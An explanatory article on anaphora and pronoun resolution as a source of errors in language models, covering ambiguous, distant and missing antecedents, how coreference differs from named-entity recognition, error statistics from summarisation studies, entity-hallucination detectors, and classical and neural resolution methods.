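# Anaphora and Pronoun Resolution as a Source of Error in Language Models

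## What anaphora is and how a reference goes wrong

Anaphora is the use of a word or phrase whose meaning depends on something elsewhere in the text. In "Marta opened the letter and read it", a reader knows what "it" refers to only because "the letter" comes earlier. Linguists call the dependent expression an *anaphor*, the expression it depends on the *antecedent*, and connecting the two *resolution*. Pronouns are the most familiar anaphors, but expressions such as "the firm", "this" and "the purchase" are often anaphors too.

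Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process anaphors in almost every text. A model that connects an anaphor to the wrong antecedent will usually still produce a well-formed answer, but it will be about the wrong person or thing.

Two invented sentences contain most of the difficulties:

> Marta handed Ines the contract before she left for Lisbon. The firm had sent it in March.

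"It" is easy to resolve. It must refer to the contract because nobody sends a city, even though Lisbon is also singular and closer to the pronoun. "She" is harder because the grammar allows both Marta and Ines. Marta may have handed the contract over before her own trip, or Ines may have needed it to take with her. "The firm" poses a different problem, since no firm has been mentioned before.

In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call any expression that refers to something a *mention*. Leaving the date aside, the example has seven mentions: "Marta", "Ines", "the contract", "she", "Lisbon", "the firm" and "it". A *cluster* is all the mentions of one entity. "The contract" and "it" form a cluster of two, while "Lisbon" and "the firm" are each a cluster of one. "She" belongs with either "Marta" or "Ines",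 but it is unclear which. Coreference resolution is the task of finding the mentions in a text and sorting them into clusters. It differs from named-entity recognition, which labels "Marta" as a person and "Lisbon" as a place.

Usage of "anaphor" varies. Jurafsky and Martin follow the common practice in computing and apply it to any mention that has an antecedent, including a repeated name such as a second "Marta". A narrower usage covers only expressions that cannot be interpreted without the antecedent. It suits the study of errors better, because a repeated name provides information that "she" does not. Even the narrower definition has unclear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* entry points out that "bank" in "the bank of the river" also depends on nearby words for its meaning, yet nobody calls it an anaphor. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", "he"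 is an anaphor but does not refer to a particular man.

### The main kinds

| Kind | Example | Anaphor | Antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronoun | Marta read the contract and signed it. | it | the contract |
| Demonstrative | Ines said the deadline had moved. Marta doubted this. | this | the whole claim about the deadline |
| Description | Marta works for a small law firm. The firm has six lawyers. | the firm | a small law firm |
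| Reference to an event | The firm bought a rival. The purchase took a year. | the purchase | the act of buying |
| Plural with separate antecedents | Marta phoned Ines, and they agreed on a date. | they | Marta and Ines together |
| Dropped pronoun (Czech) | Marta odjela do Lisabonu. Vrátila se v březnu. ("Marta left for Lisbon. Came back in March.") | the unspoken subject of "came back" | Marta |

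Only the first and third rows are simple matches between one noun phrase and another. A demonstrative can stand for something that no single phrase expresses. In an example Jurafsky and Martin adapt from an older one, Soleil tells someone that Beau just opened a restaurant. The listener can then use *that* to refer to Soleil's act of saying it (*that* was a lie), to the claim (*that* was false), or to the choice of words (*that* was a funny way to describe the situation). References to events cause a related problem, because the antecedent is often a verb and a system that searches only nouns will miss it.

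Plural pronouns can be ambiguous about who belongs to the group. If Tom and Dick went to a restaurant with Harry and "they" ate a pizza, it is unclear whether Harry had any. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, discuss this case and another in which an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere. "It" most likely refers to the train, which the text never mentions, so the reader has to infer it from the joined engine and boxcar.

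Chinese, Japanese, Italian and Czech allow speakers to drop pronouns, so a system working in these languages must first detect the gap and then fill it. Polish also allows speakers to drop subject pronouns, and whether they do affects how listeners interpret the sentence. *Pronominal anaphora resolution in Polish* reports an experiment in which participants took a dropped pronoun to mean the subject of the earlier clause 79.7% of the time, and a spoken one to mean the object 90.8% of the time. A translation into English loses that signal because "she" has to appear either way.

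Some expressions look like anaphors but are not. "It" in "it is raining" refers to nothing. "The New York Times" needs no antecedent, and Jurafsky and Martin cite corpus studies in which more than half of the "the" phrases in news text were not anaphoric. Counting every "it" and "the" as an anaphor therefore gives too high a total. A few pronouns refer to something later in the text, as "she" does in "Before she left, Marta signed", so the usual search through the earlier text will not find what they refer to.

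### Ambiguous, far back, or missing

Most anaphors cause no trouble. The evidence on language models concentrates on three conditions in which they might: the antecedent is ambiguous, far back in the text, or missing from it.

"She" in the example is an ambiguous pronoun, one with two or more antecedents that readers find plausible. In *Language specific preferences in anaphor resolution*, Hemforth, Konieczny and colleagues (2010) gave people similar sentences, such as "The postman met the street-sweeper before he went home", and asked them to fill in who went home. English and German readers chose the subject, the postman, more often, while French readers chose the street-sweeper. Hemforth and colleagues attributed this to habit. French speakers who mean the postman normally use a construction without a pronoun, so they come to associate the pronoun with the street-sweeper. English has such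 a construction too ("before going home"), but English speakers use it less. In a count of 100 English sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the antecedent was the subject in 64%. If sentences like the one about Marta follow the same pattern, a reader who always picks Marta will be wrong about a third of the time.

Suppose someone gives a model the two sentences and asks who went to Lisbon. The answer "Marta went to Lisbon after handing over the contract" is fluent but may be false. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tested a similar situation by asking GPT-4o and four other models "Why can it fly?" after a conversation that had introduced, for instance, a helicopter, an owl and a drum. The models tended to answer for one of the candidates or cover all of them, where a person might hedge or ask which one was meant. Covering both the helicopter and the owl is reasonable, but answering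 for only one hides the ambiguity.

The reader may not see the choice either. *Children's use of gesture in ambiguous pronoun interpretation* reports that adult listeners mostly do not appear to notice the ambiguity in sentences like "John visited Sam during his summer vacation", and quickly infer what the speaker meant. Listeners can use stress, gesture and shared knowledge, which a pasted document lacks, and it is less clear how far this finding applies to reading. Ambiguous pronouns slowed readers down in some experiments and sped them up in others. Creemers and Meyer (2022), in *The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing*, attribute the conflict to how deeply the participants were reading. A broader theory holds that people leave ambiguities unresolved unless the task forces them to decide. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed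 the 21 studies that had tested this theory directly on healthy adults and found mixed support. Much of that support came from words with two meanings and sentences with two structures, so it is weak evidence about pronouns.

People can see the ambiguity when someone points it out. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), where the instructions offered "ambiguous" as a possible answer, the consistency of human answers shifted about four times as much as that of the models when the pronoun became truly ambiguous. A person skimming a chatbot's summary gets no such instruction, and people don't reliably ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looks at dialogues in which an architect instructs a builder. Their clarification questions rarely target an ambiguous phrase directly, and an unresolved ambiguity can need sorting out several turns later.

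Distance causes a different difficulty, because the text does contain a single right answer. If forty pages separated the two example sentences, and those pages mentioned a lease, an invoice and a second contract, a writer would probably not use a bare "it". Jurafsky and Martin note that pronouns usually refer to something introduced one or two sentences back, while descriptions can refer to something earlier than that. Long-range references are therefore more often "the contract" or "the firm" than "it", and a description makes clear what it refers to only if nothing else in between fits it.

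*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta et al., 2026) describes why resolving an anaphor is hard for people. If the antecedent appeared only a sentence or two earlier, it is still in working memory. If it appeared further back, the reader has to use the anaphor as a cue to search a mental model of the whole text. In one of the paper's examples, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, goes home for a tool, and later regrets having kicked "the metal furniture". Readers take longer over that phrase if the trip took two hours than if it took ten minutes, although the number of sentences is the same. The phrase is a good cue for a chair, which is a typical piece of furniture, but would be a worse one for a stool. If the mechanic also walks past a desk, the desk competes with the chair as a possible antecedent. Language models don't reread or forget the way people do, so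 whether they show the same weaknesses has to be tested.

The wrong answer in the forty-page version would be something like "The firm sent the lease in March." The sender and the month are right, but the document is wrong. To catch the error, the reader would have to go back through the forty pages, which is probably what they were using the model to avoid.

The distance between a pronoun and the name it refers to can also build up in small steps. A long memo may give Ines's name once and then use "she" for ten pages. Each "she" has an antecedent a sentence or so back, but answering a question about what Ines decided depends on the whole chain. If a model gets one link wrong, it may attribute the rest of her decisions to someone else.

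"The firm" shows the third condition, a missing antecedent, because the text given to the model does not contain what the anaphor refers to. People often fill small gaps of this kind through what linguists call a bridging inference. Told that someone went to a superb restaurant and that the chef had just opened it, a reader assumes the chef is the restaurant's, because restaurants have chefs. The text around "the firm" does not support a similar inference, since the firm could be Marta's employer, Ines's employer, or the other party to the contract.

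A pronoun's antecedent can be missing from the model's input. Someone may paste only the second sentence of the example, or open a new chat and type "Is it still valid?" while looking at a document the model cannot see. A search tool may pass along a paragraph that begins "She was born in Warsaw" without the title of the page, which is about Marie Curie. The safe reply is to ask who or what is meant, or to point out that the text gives no name. Answering "Marta's firm sent the contract in March" is risky because every detail comes from the source except the name "Marta". A reader who made the same inference will see nothing wrong with it. The person who typed "Is it still valid?" is in a worse position, because they know which document they meant and will assume the answer is about it.

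### Resolution on the way to another answer

Users rarely ask a language model what a pronoun refers to, as tests such as the Winograd sentences do. They ask for a summary, a date or a translation, and the model has to resolve the reference to produce it. Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU, which moved blocks around a simulated world on typed instructions, already had to work out which block the user's pronoun meant before it could move anything. Jurafsky and Martin give modern examples. An assistant that has just listed two flights must work out which one "the second one" is before it can book. A translator working from Spanish, which drops its subject pronouns, must decide whether "dice" means "he says" or "she says", and a machine translation system once used "he" for a woman professor interviewed in *El País*.

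Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes a long tradition of using this hidden step to test understanding, on the reasoning that a system that cannot work out that "he" is Robert in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school" has not understood the sentence. That reasoning is sound, but misreading a pronoun makes an answer wrong only when the question depends on that pronoun. The answer to "When did the firm send the contract?" is "in March" whoever went to Lisbon.

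Several questions remain. How does a language model identify an antecedent, and does it do so better or worse than programs built only for coreference? How much does its accuracy fall when the antecedent is ambiguous, distant or absent? In ordinary use, how many wrong answers come from a bad link, and does replacing the pronouns with names prevent those errors? The density of anaphors in a query (their number divided by its length in words) might also help predict a wrong answer before the model gives one. The running example has three anaphors in 17 words, a density of 0.18, and two of the three are problematic. "Marta read the contract, signed it, filed it and forgot it" has a higher density, 0.27 (three in 11 words), but its references are clear.

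## How coreference resolution differs from named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the proper names in a text, often along with dates and amounts, and labels each with a type such as person or place. Like coreference resolution, it starts by marking words that stand for people and things. Entity linking, a third task, matches a mention to an entry in a database, such as a Wikipedia page. The table shows what each task would ideally produce for the running example, "Marta handed Ines the contract before she left for Lisbon. The firm had sent it in March."

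| Expression | NER | Coreference resolution | Entity linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | person | a cluster, perhaps with "she" | no entry |
| Ines | person | a cluster, perhaps with "she" | no entry |
| the contract | – | same cluster as "it" | no entry |
| she | – | Marta's cluster or Ines's | no entry |
| Lisbon | place | a cluster of one | Lisbon, Portugal |
| the firm | – | a cluster of one | no entry |
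| it | – | same cluster as "the contract" | no entry |
| March | date | left aside here | no entry |

NER returns four expressions and coreference resolution returns seven, and only Marta, Ines and Lisbon appear in both outputs. NER skips "she", "it", "the firm" and "the contract", which is the antecedent of "it". A program that searched only the named entities for that antecedent would rule out the people and the date, leaving Lisbon, and would wrongly identify Lisbon as what the firm had sent.

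### Labels and links

NER outputs a list of labelled spans, each of which stands alone. If a system misses the name "Ines", its label for "Marta" can still be right. Coreference resolution groups expressions, so one decision changes the meaning of others. In a passage from Jurafsky and Martin, four expressions refer to a bank's finance chief: "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". NER marks only "Victoria Chen", while coreference resolution has to group all four.

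NER usually needs little context. "Left for" suggests that a place comes next, and the capital letter suggests a name. The NER component that Durrett and Klein built for news text in *A Joint Model for Entity Analysis* (2014) used each word and the two words on either side of it. This context is occasionally too narrow. In one of their examples, a sentence reports the revenues of "Dell", which could be the computer maker or its founder, Michael Dell. The next sentence begins with "The company", which shows that "Dell" is the computer maker.

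A coreference system may have to consider every earlier mention, because each new mention can join any of them or start a new cluster. The seventh mention in the running example therefore has seven options. In a document with 500 mentions, the last one has 500 options, and there are 124,750 possible pairs of mentions. The number of NER labels does not depend on the document's length.

A coreference error can also affect more of a text than an NER error. An NER system can miss a name, cut it in the wrong place ("York" for "New York") or give it the wrong type, but such a mistake usually affects one expression. Suppose a text mentions two women and then says that "she" went to Lisbon. A coreference system that puts "she" in the wrong cluster attributes the trip to the wrong woman, along with anything that later sentences say about the traveller.

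Scoring NER is fairly simple. Suppose a system labels Marta, Ines and Lisbon correctly but misses March. Its precision (P), the share of its labels that are right, is 3/3. Its recall (R), the share of the true items that it found, is 3/4. The usual score, F1, combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.86 here. Coreference has no equally obvious unit to count. If a pronoun refers to Marta and the system links it to Ines, Marta's cluster lacks a member and Ines's has one too many, and it is debatable whether that is one error or two. The standard score, CoNLL F1, averages the scores from three ways of counting.

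Porada found that coreference datasets define coreference in competing ways and that models rank differently from one benchmark to the next. NER datasets also differ, mostly in what they tag. According to *ToMMeR* (2025), the ACE 2005 corpus tags pronouns and descriptions such as "his opponent", which ordinary NER datasets leave out.

Scores on ACE 2005 are lower than on CoNLL 2003, a standard set of news articles. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists F1 scores of about 92 to 94 for systems trained on CoNLL 2003 and 87 to 90 for systems trained on ACE 2005. GPT-3, a 2020 model, scores 90 on CoNLL 2003 and 73 on ACE 2005 when given no examples. The pronouns are probably only part of the reason, since ACE 2005 also allows one mention inside another, such as "his" in "his opponent".

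Entity linking is a third task, which matches a mention to a particular entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. NER can label "Washington" as a place, and coreference resolution can group it with a later "it", but neither establishes whether the text means the state or the capital. A linker should return nothing for Marta and Ines, since neither is in Wikipedia. The same would hold for most people in most private documents, which limits how much linking can help there. Linking can also leave an anaphor unresolved even when the link is correct. In the version that Durrett and Klein used, the correct link for "the company" was Wikipedia's article on companies in general, even when the company was Dell.

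### How researchers combined the tasks

The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) programme, which began with a pilot study in 1999 and produced the ACE 2005 corpus, made coreference part of finding entities. In an earlier series of evaluations, the Message Understanding Conferences, systems had to identify the words on the page that were names. *The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) Program* (Doddington, Mitchell et al., 2004) describes a more abstract task, entity detection and tracking. A system had to find every mention of an entity, "whether a name, a description, or a pronoun", and group the mentions that referred to the same one. Annotators likewise tagged the mentions first, then reviewed the whole document to connect them.

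ACE tracked only seven types of entity: people, organisations, locations, facilities, weapons, vehicles, and "geo-political entities" such as countries and cities. In the running example, an ACE system would have had to track Marta, Ines, "she", Lisbon and "the firm", but could have ignored "the contract" and "it" because a contract is none of these types.

Pronouns make even the labelling harder, because they have no type of their own. The survey *Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (2021) gives the example of "its", which stands for an organisation in a phrase about its employees and a country in a phrase about its capital. A system cannot label the word without some idea of what it refers to.

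The ACE scoring formula gave each entity a value:

> value of an entity = (value for its type) × (sum of the values of its mentions)

The scoring formula weighted each mention by whether it was a name, a description or a pronoun. In an example from Daumé and Marcu's *A Large-Scale Exploration of Effective Global Features* (2009), Bill Clinton gives a speech to the Senate, and "the President" then outlines "his" plan to "them". With invented weights of 1 for a name, 0.5 for a description and 0.1 for a pronoun, Clinton's cluster is worth 1.6. A system loses 6% of that if it misses "his" and 63% if it misses "Bill Clinton". The formula also reduced the penalty for putting a genuine mention in the wrong cluster, because the system had already lost the credit for the right one.

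Daumé and Marcu built a system that found mentions and grouped them in a single process. It read from left to right, choosing at each step how many words to take, what type of entity they referred to, whether they were a name, description or pronoun, and which cluster they belonged to. On the 2004 ACE test it scored 79.4 out of 100, against 78.1 for a version that found the mentions first and grouped them afterwards. Without the grouping, the scores were almost equal (85.6 and 85.3), so the joint approach helped mainly with coreference. Pronouns were still the largest source of error, and Daumé and Marcu point out that the ACE score hid this because it gave pronouns little weight.

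The 2014 system by Durrett and Klein added entity linking. For each mention it chose an antecedent *a* (an earlier mention, or none), a type *t* and a Wikipedia title *e*. Leaving out a detail about how it searched Wikipedia, the probability of a full set of choices for a text *x* was

> p(a, t, e | x) ∝ exp(θ · f(a, t, e, x))

where *f* lists features of the text and the choices, and θ holds the weight that the system learned for each feature. Some features compared the types of two mentions, but they counted only if the system linked those mentions. Linking "the company" to "Dell" therefore made it more likely that Dell was an organisation. The influence also ran the other way. In a sentence about Donald Layton taking the helm of Freddie Mac after "his" previous job or some similar event, a system might take Freddie Mac for a man and a possible antecedent. Wikipedia shows that it is a company,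 which leaves Layton.

The joint model did better than separate systems on all three tasks. But type information helps resolve a pronoun only when the candidates have different types. For example, it rules out Lisbon as the antecedent of "she" but does not help choose between Marta and Ines, who are both people.

### Correct names attached to the wrong facts

A simple way to check an AI answer against a document is to run NER on the answer and flag any name or date that is not in the document. This would catch "Clara left for Lisbon" and "The firm sent the contract in April". It would pass "Ines sent Marta the contract in March", which is false but uses only names and dates from the document. It would also pass "Ines left for Lisbon", which is true only if "she" in the document refers to Ines.

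Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles to measure how often different kinds of error occur. Three crowd workers judged each summary sentence by sentence and assigned any factual error to one of seven categories. An *entity error* puts the wrong person or thing in a role, or swaps two of them. A *coreference error* is a pronoun or similar reference in the summary whose antecedent is wrong or missing. In their example, a summary begins with the approval of an Ebola vaccine and continues "They say", meaning scientists it never mentioned.

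The table gives results for CNN/Daily Mail, one of the two article collections, where summaries averaged three sentences. Seq2Seq, Pointer-Generator and Bottom-Up are older neural networks, and Pointer-Generator copies much of its text from the article. BERTSum and BART build on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that had already been trained on large amounts of text. Each figure in the last two columns is the share of summaries that were faulty multiplied by the share of those with that kind of error. A summary can contain both kinds of error.

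| System | Summaries with any factual error | Summaries with an entity error | Summaries with a coreference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 75% | 34% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 63% | 35% | 11% |
| Pointer-Generator | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| BERTSum | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| BART | 24% | 6% | 8% |

BART made entity errors about a sixth as often as Seq2Seq, but coreference errors almost as often. As a result, coreference errors appeared in 33% of BART's faulty summaries, compared with 15% of Seq2Seq's. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that pretraining had mostly fixed errors within a single statement, while errors between statements remained a challenge. Each system wrote only 250 summaries of these articles, so a difference such as 6% against 8% means little. All five systems are also far weaker than current models, so the rates are out of date.

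The coreference column probably understates the problem. It covers only references within the summary, so if a system misread "she" in an article and wrote "Ines left for Lisbon", the workers would have recorded an entity error. The workers also missed many coreference errors. When two of them marked one and the third disagreed, the third had chosen "not an error" about 70% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article know who "they" are and don't notice that the summary doesn't identify them. Ordinary readers have not read the article, so the same references may confuse them.

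Automatic checks also did poorly on these errors. Two of the checks that Pagnoni and colleagues tested generate questions from a summary and compare the summary's answers with the article's. Their scores correlated negatively with errors between statements, possibly because the checks were trained on questions about entities. FactCC, another check, was trained on artificial mistakes, including swapped pronouns, but its scores were nearly unrelated to this group of errors.

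The frequency of coreference errors depends on the length of the text. XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries, had almost no coreference errors, although 92% of its summaries contained some error. *FRSUM* (2022), a later study that used the same seven categories, found so few coreference errors that it put them under "other". A pronoun with a missing antecedent is less likely in a single sentence. We can't infer much from these results about long chatbot answers, which can introduce someone in one paragraph and use "she" for several more.

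Later research does not provide a reliable rate either, because studies sort errors differently. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) surveyed earlier work and listed eight studies that counted entity errors, four that counted coreference errors and three that counted pronoun errors. *Mycelium* (2026) compares newer benchmarks, which also sort errors differently. TofuEval, which covers dialogue summaries, has a category for "mis-referencing". FAVA-Bench has categories for entity and relation errors but none for reference, and RAGTruth sorts errors by whether they contradict the source or lack support in it. FAVA-Bench and RAGTruth would both count a wrong link as an error, but their totals would not show that a pronoun caused it.

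Relation errors, which connect real people or things in the wrong way, are the closest category to coreference errors in much recent work. "Ines sent Marta the contract" is one. *CHI* (2026) divides errors in summaries into entity, relation and quantity errors. Relation errors outnumber entity errors in all four fields it covers, by 42.5% to 38.2% in news, 48.9% to 33.6% in law, 51.8% to 28.4% in medicine, and 35.7% to 25.1% in finance, where quantity errors are the most common. A misread pronoun can produce a relation error, but so can a wrong verb, so these figures do not measure anaphora errors.

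Relation errors are also harder to detect than entity errors. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested models on spotting errors in several languages. In every language, entity errors were the easiest to find, followed by relation errors and then errors that affected a whole sentence.

### Detectors that score an answer name by name

Checks on names have become much better at what they are designed for. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a detector that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They asked open models such as Llama for long answers packed with specifics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date, quantity or citation as supported or not. With these labels, Obeso and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal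 state. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it calculates

> p = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A name gets the highest score of any of its tokens.

The best version of the probe, which also adjusted the model slightly, reached an AUC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, meaning that a randomly chosen unsupported item scored higher than a randomly chosen supported one 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. When Obeso and colleagues let each method wrongly flag 10% of the supported items, the probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. The probe did about as well on medical questions, which were not in its training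 data. It worked about equally well across types of item such as people, organisations and dates.

These results are useful because a fabricated citation or an invented drug trial can do real harm and may be hard for a reader to notice. However, the labels were imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. When Llama-3.3-70B stopped answering short factual questions whenever the detector's score passed 0.5, the accuracy of its answers rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%.

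Obeso and colleagues call relational errors the core limitation of their method, because such errors often contain no invented name to flag, but the probe can still catch some of them. Claude was instructed to count a name as correct only if it was also right in its context, so a real person in the wrong role could receive an error label. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase when it could not attribute the error to a single name, as in a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The probe also recognised wrong answers to mathematics problems well, with an AUC of about 0.88, although mathematics has no names to check. It may therefore have picked up a general sign that the model is wrong, which could extend to misread pronouns, though Obeso and colleagues did not test that.

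The detector is unlikely to catch the error about Lisbon reliably. Its labels come from facts on the web, and no web search can establish which of two private people went to Lisbon. Obeso and colleagues did not design it for answers that contradict a document the user has supplied. The labels also concern names, dates, quantities and citations, so an answer that says "she left for Lisbon" without naming anyone leaves the detector little to score except the city, which is correct. Names in the question are no more informative, since Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Good Query?* that their presence did not predict a wrong answer.

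Checking relations requires coreference resolution. To decide whether "She left for Lisbon" is true, a checker must work out who "she" is. When Obeso and colleagues asked models to judge single sentences from their own answers, they kept the earlier conversation in view, partly because a pronoun may have no clear referent without it. One of the checks in the 2021 study by Pagnoni and colleagues broke texts into statements of who did what to whom, and replaced each pronoun or description with the main mention in its coreference cluster before comparing them. The check therefore depends on the quality of those clusters. *CHI* reports failures on long coreference chains, where it sometimes counts one entity as several. If a checker makes the same wrong choice about "she" as the model did, it will approve the wrong answer.

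## How classical systems and language models find an antecedent

The first programs that resolved pronouns followed hand-written rules. Later programs learned from annotated text how to score each possible antecedent. A language model only predicts the next word, so any resolution happens inside the network as it produces an answer. These methods differ in how they handle "she" and "it" in the running example: "Marta handed Ines the contract before she left for Lisbon. The firm had sent it in March."

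### Rules

Jerry Hobbs published the best-known early algorithm in 1978. It searches a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. In this simplified tree for the first sentence, S marks a sentence or clause, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase:

```
S
├── NP: Marta
└── VP
    ├── handed
    ├── NP: Ines
    ├── NP: the contract
    └── S (before ...)
        ├── NP: she
        └── VP
            ├── left for
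            └── NP: Lisbon
```

Tetreault (2001), in *A Corpus-Based Evaluation of Centering and Pronoun Resolution*, sets out the algorithm in nine steps. In outline, the search starts at the pronoun and climbs the parse tree to the nearest clause or noun phrase above it. It then checks the branches to the left of that path, from left to right and one level at a time. If nothing there agrees with the pronoun in gender, number and person, it climbs further. If it reaches the top of the sentence without a match, it moves to the previous sentence.

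The search starts at "she" and climbs to the clause "she left for Lisbon". It finds nothing to the left of the pronoun, so it climbs again to the whole sentence. The first noun phrase there is "Marta", which agrees with "she", so the search stops before reaching "Ines".

The search starts at "it" and immediately reaches the top of the second sentence. "The firm" lies to the left, but at this step the algorithm accepts a noun phrase only if another noun phrase or clause separates it from the top. This condition keeps the algorithm from reading "the firm had sent it" as "the firm had sent itself". The search then moves to the first sentence, rejects "Marta" and "Ines" because neither agrees with "it", and accepts "the contract" before reaching "Lisbon", which is deeper in the tree. The answer is right, although the algorithm has no information about what firms usually send.

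Hobbs checked the algorithm by hand on 300 pronouns from a history chapter, a novel and a news article, leaving out uses of "it" for the time or the weather. It resolved 88.3% of them correctly. Adding constraints on meaning, such as a rule that a city cannot be sent, raised this to 91.7%. *Pronoun Resolution Papers*, a list of his work from the research institute ISI, includes a companion paper on 38 published examples that the algorithm does not handle.

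Hobbs's algorithm takes no account of what a passage is about. Centering theory does. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein (1995), in *Centering*, propose that each utterance leaves behind a ranked list of the things it mentioned, with the subject first, then the objects, then everything else. The *center* of the next utterance is the highest-ranked thing on that list that it mentions again. Two rules follow:

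1. If an utterance uses a pronoun for anything on the list, it must use one for the center.
2. A text reads more smoothly if the center stays the same and keeps the top rank than if it drops in rank, and a change of center is least smooth.

Grosz and colleagues support the ranking with invented passages. In one passage, similar to the running example, Susan gives Betsy a pet hamster, and the next sentence is "She reminded her that such hamsters were quite shy." A third sentence reads well if it begins "She asked Betsy" but badly if it begins "She told Susan", which many people find unacceptable. Grosz and colleagues conclude that Susan, the subject, has become the center, and that a writer who uses a pronoun for Betsy must also use one for Susan.

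The ranking gives the same answers as Hobbs for the running example. Marta is the subject, so she is the first choice for "she". For "it", a program would skip the two women and choose the contract, which outranks Lisbon because it is an object.

The two methods can disagree when there is more context:

> Ines had been packing all week. Marta handed her the contract before she left for Lisbon.

Most readers would now take "she" to be Ines. Hobbs's algorithm would still choose Marta, the first name in the sentence. Centering can choose Ines if a program treats "before she left for Lisbon" as an utterance of its own. The center of "Marta handed her the contract" is Ines, because she is the only person carried over from the first sentence. The center stays the same if "she" means Ines but changes if it means Marta, and the second rule disfavours a change. Brennan, Friedman and Pollard built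 a program on this idea in 1987. It generated the possible readings, discarded those that broke the rules and ranked the rest by how smoothly the center moved. Tetreault's own program, Left-Right Centering, leaves out the second rule and searches the current sentence from left to right, so it would choose Marta.

Centering can also suggest the wrong antecedent. In another passage by Grosz and colleagues, Terry calls Tony at 6 AM, and the next sentence begins "He was sick and furious". The reader takes "he" to be Terry, who has been the center, until "sick" shows that it must be Tony. Grosz and colleagues give this as an example of confusing writing, and their theory is mainly about how hard a text is to follow. Tetreault points out that centering is not a method for resolving pronouns, and that its ability to resolve them is a side effect.

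In 2010 Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford built a *multi-pass sieve*, which applies sets of rules one after another, starting with the most precise. It links exact repetitions of a name early and resolves pronouns last. Each pass can build on the clusters from earlier passes. For example, if an early rule links the two phrases in "Robin Novak, the chairwoman", the pronoun rules can later accept Novak as the antecedent of "she", even though the name "Robin" alone doesn't indicate gender. No name recurs in the running example, so the early passes find nothing. The pronoun pass then checks the candidates in much the same order as Hobbs's search and chooses Marta and the contract.

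All of these programs choose Marta without indicating that Ines was also possible. *CogNIAC* (Baldwin, 1997) is more cautious and resolves a pronoun only when its rules leave a single antecedent. For some pronouns, its precision was above 90% while it resolved at least 60% of them. A strict version of that requirement would leave "she" unresolved, which is the right outcome for an ambiguous pronoun. It would probably also leave "it" unresolved, because grammar alone does not exclude Lisbon.

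### Scoring every candidate

Rule-based programs such as the sieve did better than every learned system until about 2013, according to Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*. Their own system learned the whole task from annotated clusters, with no parse tree and no hand-written rules for finding mentions. It treats every stretch of up to ten words as a possible mention. For each stretch *i* it considers earlier stretches *j* as antecedents, together with a dummy option ε that means "no antecedent". The scores are

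> s(i, j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i, j)
>
> s(i, ε) = 0

where s_m measures how much a stretch looks like a mention and s_a measures how well *j* fits as the antecedent of *i*. The system turns the scores into probabilities:

> P(j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, y))

The sum runs over all the options *y*, including the dummy. With invented numbers, the calculation for "she" might look like this:

| Option | s_m("she") | s_m(option) | s_a | Total | Probability |
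|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Ines | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 37% |
| the contract | 2.0 | 1.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.1% |
| no antecedent | – | – | – | 0 | 3% |

The system picks Marta and puts "she" in her cluster. The cluster does not show that Ines came close, but the scores do.

For "it", suppose the mention scores are 1.9 for the pronoun and 1.0 for "the contract", and the antecedent score is 1.2, for a total of 4.1. If Lisbon's total is 1.2 and everything else is well below zero, the contract gets about 93% of the probability.

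A neural network processes each sentence in both directions and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each stretch of words. Smaller networks use these vectors to compute the scores s_m and s_a. The network that computes s_a also receives the distance between the two stretches, the genre of the text and whether the same person is speaking. When Lee and colleagues removed the features for distance and stretch length, the CoNLL F1 score on their development set (texts set aside for tuning) fell by 3.8 points, more than when they removed any other part.

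The network processes each sentence separately, so the vector for "it" reflects only the words "The firm had sent it in March". To link the pronoun to the contract, the system must have learned from other texts that a contract is something a firm might send. The training data marks clusters of mentions but not which earlier mention is the antecedent, so training rewards the system for choosing any earlier mention in the correct cluster.

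The system would probably assign "the firm" to the dummy option, since no earlier expression fits it and their scores should all be negative. That is a reasonable result, but the system should also return it for "Marta", the first mention of someone new, and would return it for a stretch such as "handed Ines the", which is not a mention at all. A result of "no antecedent" therefore does not indicate that the text is missing something.

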